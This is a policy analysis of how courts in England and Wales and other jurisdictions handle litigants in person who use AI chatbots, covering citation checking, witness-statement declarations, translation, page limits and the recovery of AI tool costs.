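Adding a few words would not easily have extended the practice direction to the homeowner. *Ayinde* sets out what lawyers must check, so a committee can consolidate it, but the authorities on litigants in person differ. The interim report said that they must not knowingly mislead the court, whereas Lord Justice Baker said in *D (A Child)* that every party must make sure the cases they cite are genuine and support the argument. To write even one sentence about the homeowner's duty, the committee would have to choose between these standards, and its choice would decide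 whether an honest mistake put her in breach.

A practice direction that covers only lawyers could also confuse the people it leaves out. The homeowner might read it online, see that legal representatives must verify citations, and conclude that she does not have to. The builder's solicitor might argue that she should have met the same standard, because under *Barton* litigants in person are expected to learn the rules for each step they take. The committee could prevent both misunderstandings by stating who each part of the direction applies to, without waiting for the Council to finish its work on litigants in person.

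### How the Council weighs access to justice against accuracy

The Civil Justice Council said its February proposals sought a balance between using technology to improve access to justice "by improving efficiency and reducing costs" and the courts' need to maintain confidence in the rule of law. When the final report came out, Vos put the second aim more strongly. He said that AI could support civil justice, but that its use "must not compromise the accuracy, reliability or integrity" of what the court receives. Taken literally, this makes accuracy a condition of using AI, so it cannot be traded against access. In February the group had taken almost the opposite approach to litigants in person, treating access to justice as a reason to hesitate before regulating them.

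For lawyers, the two aims are fairly easy to reconcile. A solicitor who saves three hours by drafting with AI can spend one of them checking the result. If she doesn't, she and her firm face the consequences. Under the recommendations, lawyers are therefore free to use AI and responsible for what they file.

When a litigant in person uses a chatbot, they get the benefit, but much of the cost falls on the other side. The homeowner gets a free defence. The builder may then pay his solicitor for two hours spent looking for cases that don't exist, and he may never recover the money. AI has then mostly moved the cost of the dispute to the builder rather than reduced it. Access to justice matters for the builder too. If he has no lawyer either, the homeowner's false citations make it harder for him to present his case.

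The report does not settle how to balance these interests. For now, litigants in person can use AI freely when they write legal argument, and judges and opponents are left to find the errors after filing. This favours access over accuracy, at least until a judge reacts. It results from the limits of the group's remit, and the group did not consult on whether it was right.

### Reasons to wait

The group's remit covered only lawyers and experts. If it had drafted duties for litigants in person, it would have addressed a question it had not discussed with the Council or the public.

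The lack of consultation is the stronger objection. People who responded in the spring had no draft rule for litigants in person to comment on, and no advice charity appears to have published a response. According to its *CJC consultation cover sheet* (2026), the Council aims to explain the basis for its conclusions. It would have struggled to do so for a rule that it had not proposed and whose effects nobody had measured.

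Mistakes in such a rule would also be hard to correct. The Law Society and the Bar Council would quickly tell the rule committee if a new duty on lawyers proved unworkable, but a homeowner who lost her defence because she misunderstood a question about AI would probably not report it. Most County Court judgments never appear online, so the committee might not hear about many people like her for years.

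### What happens in the meantime

These are good reasons not to impose a binding duty yet, but they don't fully explain the delay. In February the group suggested a possible further report on litigants in person, and it raised the subject again in its July update. The Council could have widened the group's remit, as it had for experts, or started a second inquiry in the spring. Eight months after the interim report, the recommendation had become urgent, but the work had not begun.

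Each quarter, 40,000 to 50,000 defended County Court claims involve at least one party without a lawyer. If a second inquiry took 21 months like the first, another 280,000 to 350,000 such claims would pass through the courts before it reported. If one in six involved a chatbot, the proportion JUSTICE found among people with legal disputes, that would be roughly 50,000 claims. The true share could be much higher, because someone facing a court deadline has more reason to ask for help. Nobody knows how many of these claims would contain an invented case, and the number might be small.

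Judges can act without waiting for the Council, and in other areas they have. Less than two weeks after the report's publication, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported an instruction in line with the group's recommendation on experts. That judge had a specific proposal to draw on, but the report gives judges no equivalent for litigants in person, so they still depend on their own guidance. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's announcement, that guidance has since April 2025 advised judges to tell litigants that they are responsible for AI-generated material "just as for any other type of evidence".

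The November decision that Rose reported, which let litigants in person recover the cost of an AI research tool, may encourage others to pay for one, and that could make their citations more reliable. But the decision covered only one set of costs, came after the case had ended, and does not help someone who can afford only a free chatbot.

The arguments for waiting apply much less to the basic advice the Law Society had asked the courts service to provide. The service could publish a short page on checking citations without a new rule, and could correct it within days if people misunderstood it. The harder questions about duties and penalties could wait for the Council.

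## How the report's other recommendations affect someone without a lawyer

Until the Council decides how to approach litigants in person, most of the report's scheme does not concern them. The main exception is evidence, because the working group wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI did not generate or influence the substantive content of their statements, and a litigant in person is often the main witness in their own case.

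Suppose a landlord asks the County Court to evict a tenant over £2,400 of unpaid rent. The tenant has no lawyer. She says the landlord told her to replace a broken boiler and deduct the cost from her rent. He denies this. A neighbour who speaks mainly Polish saw the landlord at the flat on the day the plumber came. The tenant uses a free chatbot to write her defence, her own witness statement and a skeleton argument, and to translate the neighbour's statement.

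None of the recommendations is in force yet, so the third column of the table depends on what the rule committee drafts.

| Document | What applies now | What the report would add | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Statement of truth; she must not knowingly mislead the court | Nothing | Whether she must check the cases it cites |
| Her witness statement | Her own words if practicable; statement of truth | Probably the witness declaration | Whether it binds her, and what "influenced" means |
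| Skeleton argument | She must not knowingly mislead the court | Nothing | Whether she must check the cases it cites |
| Neighbour's statement | His own language; a translation that the translator certifies; statement of truth | Probably the witness declaration, which he would make | Whether the courts will accept machine translation without a human certificate |

### The tenant's own account

The declaration would reinforce a rule that already applies to the tenant. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32*, a witness statement must be in the first person and, "if practicable", in the witness's own words. The statement replaces evidence she would otherwise give aloud. "He said fine, sort it out and knock it off the rent" will help a judge decide which of two people is telling the truth about a conversation more than a chatbot's version, "the Claimant expressly consented to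 a deduction".

A litigant without a lawyer may have some help with her witness statement. The barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) explain in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that no rule requires witnesses to draft their own statements. Police officers and lawyers often write them from what a witness has said, and a lawyer may suggest relevant facts that a draft has left out. But the statement must accurately reflect the witness's own account and contain no legal argument, and the witness must read it, or have it read to her, before she adopts it as true.

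Practice Direction 32 doesn't mention AI. The White Book, which judges and lawyers use as a commentary on the court rules, says the own-words rule generally appears to rule out drafting witness statements with generative AI. The Civil Justice Council noted this view in its interim report. The editors' view isn't a court ruling, but a judge may well follow it, and the tenant is unlikely to have heard of the book.

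The tenant may also already have to disclose the chatbot. A witness statement must describe how it was prepared, and the practice direction gives a face-to-face meeting, a telephone call and an interpreter as examples. Using a chatbot to turn her notes into numbered paragraphs seems to be part of that process, though this is an inference because the practice direction does not mention AI.

The court may refuse to admit a statement whose form breaks the practice direction, but a judge can also give permission to use it. The statement may be most of the tenant's case, so a judge would have good reason to let her rewrite it or give the evidence orally.

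Stricter rules apply to trials in the Business and Property Courts, which hear mainly commercial and property disputes. Under Practice Direction 57AC, each witness, including a party who gives evidence, must sign a confirmation that the statement sets out only their personal knowledge and recollection, in their own words. A lawyer must normally certify that the statement complies, but a litigant in person needs no certificate. The litigant should read and understand the confirmation before anyone starts drafting. The court can strike out the statement if there is reason to think that a party acted in person just to avoid the certificate.

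The tenant's case is in the County Court's ordinary list, so she won't have to sign this confirmation. But the rule committee could treat litigants in person as Practice Direction 57AC does, by removing the lawyer's part and keeping the witness's.

### Whether the declaration would bind her

In February the working group proposed an AI declaration for trial witness statements, which in most courts the lawyer would have made. The group was considering only cases with a lawyer, and a tenant without one would have had nobody to make the declaration. In the final report, the group said the witness should make it instead. Legal Futures reported that statements prepared and signed by lawyers would need no declaration unless the lawyer was giving evidence as a witness of fact.

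This change probably brings the tenant within the recommendation. She is a witness of fact because she will give evidence of what the landlord said to her. Practice Direction 32 also treats parties as ordinary witnesses, except that they must state that they are parties. Including her would also serve the group's aim for the declaration, which was to protect the integrity of evidence, because a tenant who may lose her home has more reason than most witnesses to let a chatbot improve her story.

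However, the use of AI by litigants in person was outside the group's terms of reference, and press accounts of the final report mention neither an exemption for them nor a decision to include them. The rule committee could reasonably conclude that the group had not considered how the declaration would work without a solicitor to explain it. The better reading is that the declaration would bind the tenant, but the committee needs to make this explicit.

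The committee's choice of where to put the declaration could matter even more. In February the group suggested amending Part 32 of the Civil Procedure Rules, most of which does not apply to small claims, and small claims make up most trials. The tenant's case will normally fall under Part 32, because courts put possession claims on the small claims track only if all the parties agree. But the homeowner disputing a £6,000 building bill would probably never see the declaration. Putting it in the new practice direction on AI could extend it to small claims, if the committee wanted that.

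A witness who let a chatbot write her account could not honestly make the declaration. The press accounts don't cover what should happen to her statement. Carolino reported that the declaration would not rule out any particular AI tool, so a witness could still dictate her statement to a transcription program. But the tenant's chatbot did much more than transcribe. The tenant could start again, ask the judge to accept the statement as it is, or sign the declaration without understanding it.

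The last is quite likely, since people often sign forms they have not read closely. If the committee treats the declaration like a statement of truth, an honest misunderstanding should not put her in contempt of court, because she would be in contempt only if she did not honestly believe what she signed. The mistake could still damage her case. The landlord's barrister might ask her at the hearing whether she had used ChatGPT, and a truthful "yes" would contradict a document she had signed. The judge might then doubt her account of the boiler conversation as well.

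### What counts as influencing a statement

Lawyers complained to Law360 that "influencing" a statement might include routine preparation and research. The group's closest answer, quoted by Legal Futures, was that it was concerned with "the result of such use" rather than with whether a witness had used AI or which program she had used.

This is enough to decide the easy cases. If the tenant dictates her account and a program transcribes it accurately, the transcript is her own evidence. But she can't truthfully make the declaration if a chatbot changes "he said fine" to "he expressly consented", because the change makes a casual remark sound more like a contract.

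It's much less helpful if the tenant asks a chatbot what her statement should cover. Suppose it tells her to include the date of the conversation, who else was there and what the plumber charged, and she then writes every word herself. A solicitor could properly give her the same list, but her statement may now include a paragraph about the plumber's bill that she would otherwise have left out. Nobody can tell from the paragraph whether the chatbot influenced it, because it would read the same if she had thought of the bill herself.

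The chatbot's possible effect on the tenant's memory is a harder problem. Before she writes anything, she might ask it about her chances and learn that a clear agreement with the landlord would help her. A week later, she might remember their conversation as clearer than it was. The statement of best practice attached to Practice Direction 57AC warns that human memory is "fluid and malleable" and that people may not notice when something has altered it. If that is right, she cannot know for certain whether the chatbot influenced her evidence.

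The same could happen after a talk with a friend, and the courts do not expect witnesses to avoid such talks. Practice Direction 57AC deals with this by having the witness confirm her account "to the best of my ability and recollection". Similar words in the AI declaration would solve much of the problem. The committee could also say that general information about what a statement should contain does not count as influence.

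The declaration the group proposed in February was more specific. It would have said that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. This was strict, because "rephrasing" covers most of what people ask chatbots to do with a draft. But the tenant would have understood it, and it applied to changes in her evidence rather than to everything she read beforehand. "Influenced" is harder to apply. According to the Civil Justice Council's summary of its rules, New South Wales requires only a statement that AI was not used to generate the content of an affidavit or witness statement.

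A criminal case from September 2026 shows why a ban covering only invented facts would be too narrow. In *R v Jerome Gibson*, a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, so that the offender would get the highest sentence. The statement drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy and called the officer's use of AI "deplorable". The court found that the statement had not increased the sentence, because the sentencing judge had relied only on a few facts that the victim had actually described.

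Dolan and Hill conclude that the fault lay in corrupting the evidence and that AI was only the means, which agrees with the working group's focus on the result. They also think the court's view should apply in every kind of case. Their argument is persuasive when someone uses AI to manipulate a judge, but a tenant who asks a chatbot to tidy up her own account is in a different position from an officer who writes a rhetorical statement for somebody else. Her intention may be honest, and a civil judge would not have to treat her the same way.

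### The neighbour's statement

The terms of reference exclude litigants in person, but the neighbour is a witness of fact, not a party, so that exclusion does not obviously exempt him from the declaration. The February proposals did, however, assume that a lawyer was involved. It would be odd if the neighbour had to make the declaration and the tenant, who has far more to gain from a polished statement, did not.

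A tenant whose own language is Polish must write his statement in Polish and file it with a translation. Under Practice Direction 32, the translator must sign the original and certify that the translation is accurate, so a chatbot that translates the statement in seconds still can't take responsibility for it as a translator must.

In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council was more sympathetic to machine translation than to almost any other use of AI in evidence. It said it did not want to discourage appropriate use by people without lawyers, who may be unable to pay a translator. It proposed allowing publicly available tools if the party named the tool and the other side was free to check the translation with it. The Council thought the alternative of allowing only lawyers to use machine translation in this way was "unduly restrictive". Few of the interim report's other proposals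 extended to cases without lawyers.

The press accounts of the final report mention no recommendation to adopt it, so for now the requirement for a human certificate stands. A person who knows both languages might notice a mistake in a machine translation, whereas the landlord's solicitor could put the Polish text through the same program and get the same mistake. But the cost of a professional translator could be out of proportion to the neighbour's evidence that he saw a man at a door.

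The tenant may have a cheaper way to comply. Practice Direction 32 does not require the translator to be a professional, so a bilingual friend could correct the chatbot's translation, sign the Polish original and certify the English version. In February the group asked whether the court would need to make further enquiries once a translator had accepted responsibility in this way. The press accounts do not include its answer. A friend's certificate may carry less weight if the landlord disputes the translation.

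If the neighbour's English is good enough for him to give evidence in it, he may not need a translation. Lawson's *Witness statements* discusses *Afzal v UK Insurance Ltd*, a 2023 High Court appeal about what a witness's "own language" means. The trial judge had held that a claimant broke Practice Direction 32 by making his statement in English instead of Urdu. The High Court overturned that decision, partly out of concern for access to justice, according to Legal Futures' *Challenges for claimants who are not native English speakers*. Practice Direction 57AC has the same test and accepts any language in which the witness is fluent enough to answer questions in court.

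The order in which the tenant does things also matters. Her neighbour should write or record his account in Polish first. She might naturally talk to him in simple English instead, have the chatbot write a statement from her notes, and then have it produce a Polish version for him to sign. He would then have a Polish text written by a chatbot, and he might make the declaration without knowing how she had prepared it. A solicitor would normally explain this, but the tenant has to find it out for herself.

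### If the tenant needs an expert

The boiler dispute might also need an expert, such as a heating engineer to say whether the old boiler was beyond repair. The report recommends that experts be required to declare when AI has generated or influenced the substantive content of their reports, with enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. The engineer would make this declaration, so the tenant would have no new duty.

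An expert may use AI if their report explains it, whereas a witness of fact would have to confirm that AI had not affected the content of their statement. A broad reading of "influenced" would therefore mean an extra paragraph for an expert, but could leave the tenant unable to sign. According to So, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the working group, encouraged expert witnesses in November to disclose tools that might "directly or even indirectly" influence their evidence. Her broad view for experts doesn't mean the committee should read the word as broadly for witnesses of fact.

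In February the group wanted experts to identify every AI tool they used, except administrative ones. Smith now expects the declaration to cover the method and why AI was suitable, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. She advised experts to discuss their plans with the solicitor who instructs them. The tenant has no solicitor, so the engineer would have to discuss the plans with the tenant, who may not know what to ask.

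If the engineer relied too heavily on AI, the tenant could pay for a report that the court gives little weight. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case also described by So, an independent social worker had used Copilot to produce assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge found that Copilot had influenced a significant part of the evidence, and could not give that part much weight. A declaration would at least let the tenant see the problem before the hearing.

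### No need to ask permission

The tenant does not need the court's permission to use a chatbot, and the final report does not recommend requiring it. In February the group had leaned towards an express rule on applications to use AI. It accepted that parties could already apply, but thought that such a rule might help.

The lack of an express rule on applying for approval helps most litigants in person, since an application means another form and usually a fee. But it could disadvantage someone who cannot write a readable statement without AI, perhaps because of severe dyslexia. An express rule would have shown her how to get approval before the hearing. She still has an argument, because the existing rules require a statement to be in the witness's own words only "if practicable", and the Civil Justice Council did not want to regulate accessibility software that generates no substantive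 content. She could explain in the statement how she prepared it and ask the judge to accept it.

The tenant can have a chatbot explain the landlord's claim, list the documents she needs and draft her legal argument without asking anyone's permission. But if it writes her account of the boiler conversation, that account may not be acceptable as evidence, because the own-words rule still applies.

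### The defence and the skeleton argument

The report would not require the tenant to declare that a chatbot wrote her defence or skeleton argument. Local Government Lawyer reported that the group's decision was about legal representatives, who remain responsible for these documents under their professional duties. Carolino described it more broadly, as opposition to any AI declarations beyond those for evidence. The group's reasoning supports the narrower account, because the group relied on a named lawyer taking responsibility for the document, and the tenant has no lawyer. She doesn't have to make a declaration for now because nobody has decided whether people without lawyers should.

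A judge can still ask a litigant without a lawyer whether she used AI. The recommendations leave open whether she must check the cases cited in her court documents, as Lord Justice Baker said in *D (A Child)*, or must only avoid knowingly misleading the court.

A further difficulty is that the defence may also serve as evidence. Under Practice Direction 32, a party can rely on a statement of case as evidence at a hearing other than the trial if it has a statement of truth. Under the practice direction on possession claims, parties should put all their evidence in the statement of case where possible, so the tenant's defence will probably give her account of the conversation with the landlord in the chatbot's words.

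As the press accounts describe the recommendations, a tenant who used AI to help write her account of events could file it in her defence without any declaration about AI. If she copied the same text into her witness statement, she would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced it, which would be untrue. The group separated evidence from legal argument by type of document. This works reasonably well when a solicitor keeps the two apart, but a tenant filling in a defence form has no reason to. The committee could require the declaration for any document that a party uses as evidence, but many more litigants in person would then have to make it, often on the first form they send to the court.

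## The choices now before the Council

Sir Colin Birss became Master of the Rolls on 1 November 2026, three days after the Council published his working group's report. He had already said he meant to introduce page limits in the lower courts, where most litigants in person appear. Courts in New Zealand, Singapore, the United States, Australia and Northern Ireland have written rules or guidance on AI that cover people without lawyers, and the Council could draw on these. None of these courts appears to have measured how well its approach works.

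### The first five weeks

By early December neither the Council nor the rule committee seemed to have announced any work on litigants in person. In mid-November the Council's project page still listed only the interim report, not the final one, so it is poor evidence of what the Council was doing. The barrister John Keers wrote on 1 December, in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction*, that the recommendations were with the rule committee.

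In November the House of Commons justice committee published a report on access to legal services, which Rose (2026) summarised in *MPs call for national legal service to improve access to justice*. The committee wanted the Ministry of Justice to invest in AI-assisted services that make legal help more affordable. In the longer term it wanted a single AI-assisted platform where people could find out whether their problem was a legal one, what their options were and where to get advice. It also recommended a public repository of legal information to reduce the risk of hallucinations.

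A repository could prevent some errors, but it would help the homeowner in the building dispute only if the chatbot she uses drew on it. Judgments and legislation are already free online, so the repository would be most useful if it explained the law in plain language.

Since 2 December 2025, people with cases in Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals have been able to use a smaller AI tool, built by the courts, that summarises each side's position, arguments and evidence, according to Mothership's *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025). A tool that summarises a case has fewer opportunities to invent a precedent than one that answers legal questions, but it can't assess whether a litigant has a good defence.

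The MPs addressed their proposals to the government, and a national platform is probably years away. The Council still has to decide what to do about the documents people are filing now.

Any rule the Council proposes should pass four tests. It should catch errors before the other side has paid to find them, and a person with no legal training should be able to comply with it. It should not frighten people away from help that would benefit them. And the consequences of breaking it should be fair, which is difficult when some people will break it because they have never heard of it.

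### Plain-language guidance

New Zealand's courts issued guidelines for people without lawyers in December 2023, the same month English judges received their first guidance on AI. The Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023) explains that a chatbot predicts likely words and may make up cases. Litigants are responsible for the accuracy of what they give the court. They must check a chatbot's information before using it, if possible with a lawyer, but they need not disclose using one unless the court asks.

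Singapore's courts give more practical advice about checking. The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* (2024) has applied in all of the country's main courts since October 2024, including the Small Claims Tribunals. It links to two free official websites, one for judgments and one for legislation. People without lawyers must check that each case exists, that any quotation is accurate and that the case supports their point, and they cannot rely on a chatbot to confirm a citation.

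That last instruction may be the most useful in either text, because a homeowner who doubts a citation might well ask the chatbot whether the case is real. The New Zealand judges warn that chatbots can confirm false information when asked.

In Singapore, the court can order costs against someone who does not follow the guide, disregard their document or give it less weight. New Zealand's guidelines list no penalties, and judges there have mainly referred to them after a mistake. In *LMN v STC* (2025), a plaintiff cited an Employment Court judgment that did not exist. The court reminded her to check AI-generated information but still varied an order about security for costs as she had asked, according to Thomson Reuters. In another case, a litigant withdrew a memorandum from September 2024 after the other side's lawyer pointed out that AI seemed to have written it. The court referred to the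 guidelines and said that no further comment was necessary, in a passage also quoted by Thomson Reuters.

New Zealand's Supreme Court quoted the guidelines in *Jones v Family Court of Whangarei*. Mr Jones's AI-assisted submissions gave the wrong citations for real cases, none of which was directly relevant to his application. The law firm Rainey Collins points out that people without lawyers usually lack access to the databases needed to check such citations.

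These cases show that published guidance does not stop every false citation. They can't show how many it prevented, because a litigant who looks up a case, fails to find it and deletes the citation won't appear in a judgment for it. They suggest that guidance makes it easier for judges to respond mildly, since they can refer a litigant to a public text without first deciding whether the litigant was dishonest.

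Guidance can also unintentionally discourage people from getting useful help. The New Zealand judges advise people to enter only information that is already public into a chatbot. A homeowner who took this literally couldn't mention the leaking roof or what the builder had promised, and would get only a general answer about building disputes. Sargeant's research suggests that leaving out the facts is already a common problem. It would be better to ask people to leave out names, bank details and medical records, and to tell them why.

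Guidance also dates quickly. The New Zealand text, which the Courts of New Zealand still listed as current in mid-2026, refers to Google Bard and Bing Chat, although Google and Microsoft have dropped those names. It also states that chatbots are not search engines, although many now search the web. Queensland Courts' *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines for Non-Lawyers* are more recent and mention Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The Queensland courts have also added a web page, *Using Generative AI*, with a short summary and videos, which may reach people who would not open a PDF.

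South Australia has one guidance document for litigation generally and another for self-represented litigants, according to UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026). The Council could do the same. The homeowner would then not need to work out which parts of a practice direction written for solicitors applied to her.

### Declaring the use of AI

José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, asks litigants for much more. The policy he updated in May 2025 requires both lawyers and people representing themselves to identify the AI-generated parts of a document, disclose which tools they used and certify that they have checked every citation, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*.

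The certificate is the only one of these requirements aimed directly at errors. Identifying the AI-generated parts might show a judge where to look, but someone who has written ten drafts with a chatbot may no longer know which sentences are her own. A judge can learn little about accuracy from the name of the tool, because the same chatbot can write a correct paragraph and then invent a case.

Kai Scott, another judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, has a narrower requirement. Her *Standing Order Re: Artificial Intelligence* applies only when a lawyer or an unrepresented party has used generative AI in citing a legal authority. They must disclose this in "a clear and plain factual statement", name the program and certify that they have verified every citation. A litigant who used ChatGPT only to correct her grammar has nothing to declare. This requirement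 is easier to follow and gives the judge fewer declarations to read, all concerning documents where an invented case is a real possibility.

Neither version does much about people who don't comply. The first consequence in Judge Arteaga's policy is referral to the state bar, which has no power over non-lawyers. He can also impose financial or other sanctions, but judges may be reluctant to punish an unrepresented person for not declaring. A man suing Amazon in Texas without a lawyer did not dispute that he had used AI in a motion without disclosing it, which a local rule required him to do. Amazon wanted the court to strike the motion because of this. In December 2025 the court denied his motion but declined to sanction him, according to *AI sanction cases archive* (2025), an online collection of American rulings.

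One case is weak evidence, but it supports the doubt the working group expressed in February that litigants in person would obey a declaration requirement. If those who ignore the requirement face no consequences, its main effect is to draw attention to the people who were honest.

American judges have mostly set these requirements individually. An early count in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* found 23 orders, issued by about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges. Most allowed people to use AI if they disclosed what it had produced and certified that this was accurate. A litigant therefore has to find out what her own judge requires. A single practice direction for England and Wales would avoid that problem. Some legal scholars feared that the orders would discourage people without lawyers from using AI at all, according to Law360's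 *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. That seems plausible, especially where the order mentions sanctions, but nobody appears to have measured it.

### Certifying that the cases are real

The Supreme Court of New South Wales' practice note SC Gen 23, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies when someone has used generative AI to prepare written submissions. The author must confirm in the document that the authorities cited exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case, and must not rely solely on AI to check them.

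The practice note took effect in the Supreme Court on 3 February 2025. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted it from the same day, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* extended it to all that court's proceedings from 12 January 2026. The Local Court hears smaller civil claims, so the certificate now applies to disputes much like the one between the builder and the homeowner.

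The practice note applies to people without lawyers as well as to lawyers. It warns both groups that developers may use what users type to train a model, which could make confidential information available to others. Under the state's *Guidelines Gen AI* for judges, a judge may require a litigant in person to disclose any use of AI and to explain how they verified the document.

After a few minutes on a free website, a homeowner could honestly certify that a recent case exists. Certifying that it is relevant would be much harder, because she would have to read the judgment and understand what it decided. She might sign anyway or delete the case. Deleting it would often do her no harm, since many small building disputes depend on facts, such as what happened to a roof, rather than on precedent.

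A chatbot could also write the certificate. Someone who asks for submissions that comply with the court's rules may get a draft whose last paragraph confirms that she has verified every authority, and she may sign it with the rest.

An English version could avoid some of these problems by asking only for what a lay person can do. The homeowner could give a link to each judgment she cites, on the National Archives website or BAILII. If the chatbot had invented a case, she would discover this before filing, when she couldn't find the judgment. The builder could check each link in a minute without a solicitor. The links would not prevent her from citing a real case that decided the opposite of what she claims, and she would need another way to cite the many older judgments that aren't free online.

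It would also be better to ask every litigant for links, whether or not they used AI. The New South Wales certificate is required only after AI use, so a judge who sees no certificate can't tell whether the litigant broke the rule or wrote the document without AI. In *Olsen*, nobody established where the invented case came from, but a missing link would have exposed it.

### One duty for everyone

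Northern Ireland has chosen to put litigants in person under the same practice direction as lawyers. Its Lady Chief Justice, Dame Siobhan Keegan, signed the direction on 23 November 2026, and it takes effect on 6 January 2027. It applies to civil cases at every court level, including cases already under way, but not to tribunals.

Irish Legal News' *NI: Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI in civil proceedings* reports that whoever signs, files or relies on a document is responsible for it. They must independently review and verify anything that AI helped to produce, and checking it with a second AI system is not enough. People do not routinely have to declare AI use in legal argument, but a judge can order them to disclose whether they used it, how much and what they checked. If they don't comply, the court can reject the document, exclude evidence or order costs.

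A homeowner in Belfast who copies an invented case into her defence without checking it will have breached the practice direction, even if she honestly believed the case was real. How to treat the same mistake remains an open question in England and Wales.

This duty may be harder to apply fairly than to write. Keers welcomes the decision not to ban AI or make people ask permission to use it, and agrees that responsibility should lie with whoever puts the material forward. But he is concerned that litigants in person have the same duties as everyone else without necessarily having the means to perform them, and he calls for clearer rules and practical support. "Independently verified" is an ordinary instruction to a solicitor with a legal database, but the homeowner may not know where to start. Singapore imposes a similar duty but gives litigants a list of websites they can use to check their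 material.

The penalties could also be harsher for defendants than for claimants. A claimant whose document the court rejects can usually try again, but a defendant who loses her defence may face a default judgment. If a court threw out the homeowner's defence over one false citation and the time for filing had passed, the builder might get his £6,000 without a judge considering the dispute about the roof. An English rule could avoid this by giving people without lawyers a chance to remove or correct a false citation before the court rejects the document.

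Nobody yet knows how judges in Northern Ireland will use these powers. If the Council's second inquiry takes as long as its first, the Council will have more than a year of their decisions to learn from.

The Irish Republic acted earlier and focused on evidence. Since 1 September 2026, every affidavit and witness statement in its High Court has normally had to include a declaration that generative AI did not produce the substantive content. DSBA's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* gives the wording, which is almost the same as the Council's working group proposed in February. A witness cannot make the declaration if AI has even rephrased the evidence. The Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions on the responsible use of Gen AI* encourages both litigants and practitioners to learn the rules to avoid adverse consequences.

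Singapore is more relaxed about evidence and lets people use AI for a first draft of a witness statement, provided that nobody uses it to fabricate, embellish, strengthen or dilute what the witness says. The tenant in the boiler dispute could comply with this more easily than with the Irish declaration, because she could let a chatbot organise her notes and then correct the result. But the court would be relying on her to notice that "expressly consented" is stronger than what the landlord said, and a person without legal training might think the phrase was just a more proper way of saying the same thing.

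### Five pages and unlimited exhibits

Birss's own proposal concerns the length of documents, not citations. In late September 2026 he told a conference of legal regulators that litigants in person could be limited to perhaps five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits as they liked. Rose reported that he called this an "incredibly simple" solution. He pointed out that the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some of the Business and Property Courts already have page limits, but lower courts have none. He said he proposed to do something about it, though he does not appear to have published a draft rule since taking office.

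Such a limit would save reading time. Mr Hancox's skeleton argument averaged 440 words a page, so five pages in the same format would be about 2,200 words. A judge could read that in nine minutes instead of nearly nine hours. But his appeal was in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, so a limit in the Civil Procedure Rules would not have applied to him.

A lay person can understand a five-page limit, and court staff can check compliance without knowing any law. The limit would not discourage people from using chatbots and might give them a good reason to. At the same conference, Birss described summarising text that you already know as a safe use of AI. The homeowner knows what happened to her roof, so if a chatbot cuts her ten pages to five and leaves out the form she signed, she has a fair chance of noticing.

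A page limit does almost nothing to improve accuracy. An invented case takes up one line, so a five-page defence has room for dozens. The limit might force litigants to cite fewer cases, but one who thinks precedents look impressive may cut the facts instead.

The unlimited exhibits could also bring the problem back, because a litigant or her chatbot could move the other 295 pages into an exhibit called "detailed chronology" or "legal analysis". Exhibits still need to be unlimited, since nobody should have to leave out photographs of a leaking roof to save space. The rule would therefore need to confine them to evidence such as letters, invoices and photographs, and judges would have to enforce this.

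A page limit is a particular problem for defendants because, under the Civil Procedure Rules, a defendant who does not deal with an allegation is generally taken to admit it. If the builder's solicitor files 20 pages of particulars, the homeowner may not be able to answer everything in five. The courts Birss used for comparison apply their limits to lawyers too. A limit on everyone, or one that let a defendant write as much as the claimant had, would be fairer than one that applied only to people without lawyers.

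The simplest penalty would be for the judge to stop reading after page five. This is less severe than rejecting the document, but it could still hurt someone whose best point was on page six. Staff could return the document once with a note explaining the limit, if the deadline allowed.

### Who pays for a better tool

A High Court ruling in November addressed accuracy differently, by making it easier for some litigants to afford specialist software. A County Court judge had found two tenants in their seventies in breach of their tenancy agreement and made a suspended possession order, which would have allowed their eviction if they broke its terms. The tenants couldn't afford legal advice, so they borrowed money from a relative, spent £1,488 on a subscription to an AI legal research tool and appealed without a lawyer. Their landlord, Wargrave on Thames Housing Association, eventually agreed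 that the order could not stand and that it owed them costs, but it disputed the subscription.

Rose reported no direct authority on whether a litigant in person could recover this kind of expense. In [2026] EWHC 3000 (KB), Mr Justice Sweeting first decided that the subscription was not a payment for legal services under rule 46.5, which governs the costs of litigants in person, because the tenants had bought a tool for doing their own legal work. He therefore had to decide whether the subscription was a disbursement, meaning an expense incurred for the particular case, or, as the housing association argued, part of the general cost of conducting litigation.

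He applied the ordinary test and saw no need for a special category for AI. The expense had to qualify as a disbursement, and the tenants had to have incurred it reasonably and proportionately for the litigation. Courts had taken the same approach to earlier technology, such as electronic disclosure platforms. The tenants had bought the subscription specifically for this case, and it had made "a real contribution" to how they presented their case.

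Sweeting J also relied on equality of arms, the principle that neither side should be at an unfair disadvantage in presenting its case. Lawyers can use the AI tools their firms already have, and he thought it would be "an odd outcome" if litigants in person were in effect unable to use similar ones. Disallowing the cost might also deprive the court of the help that responsible use of AI can bring.

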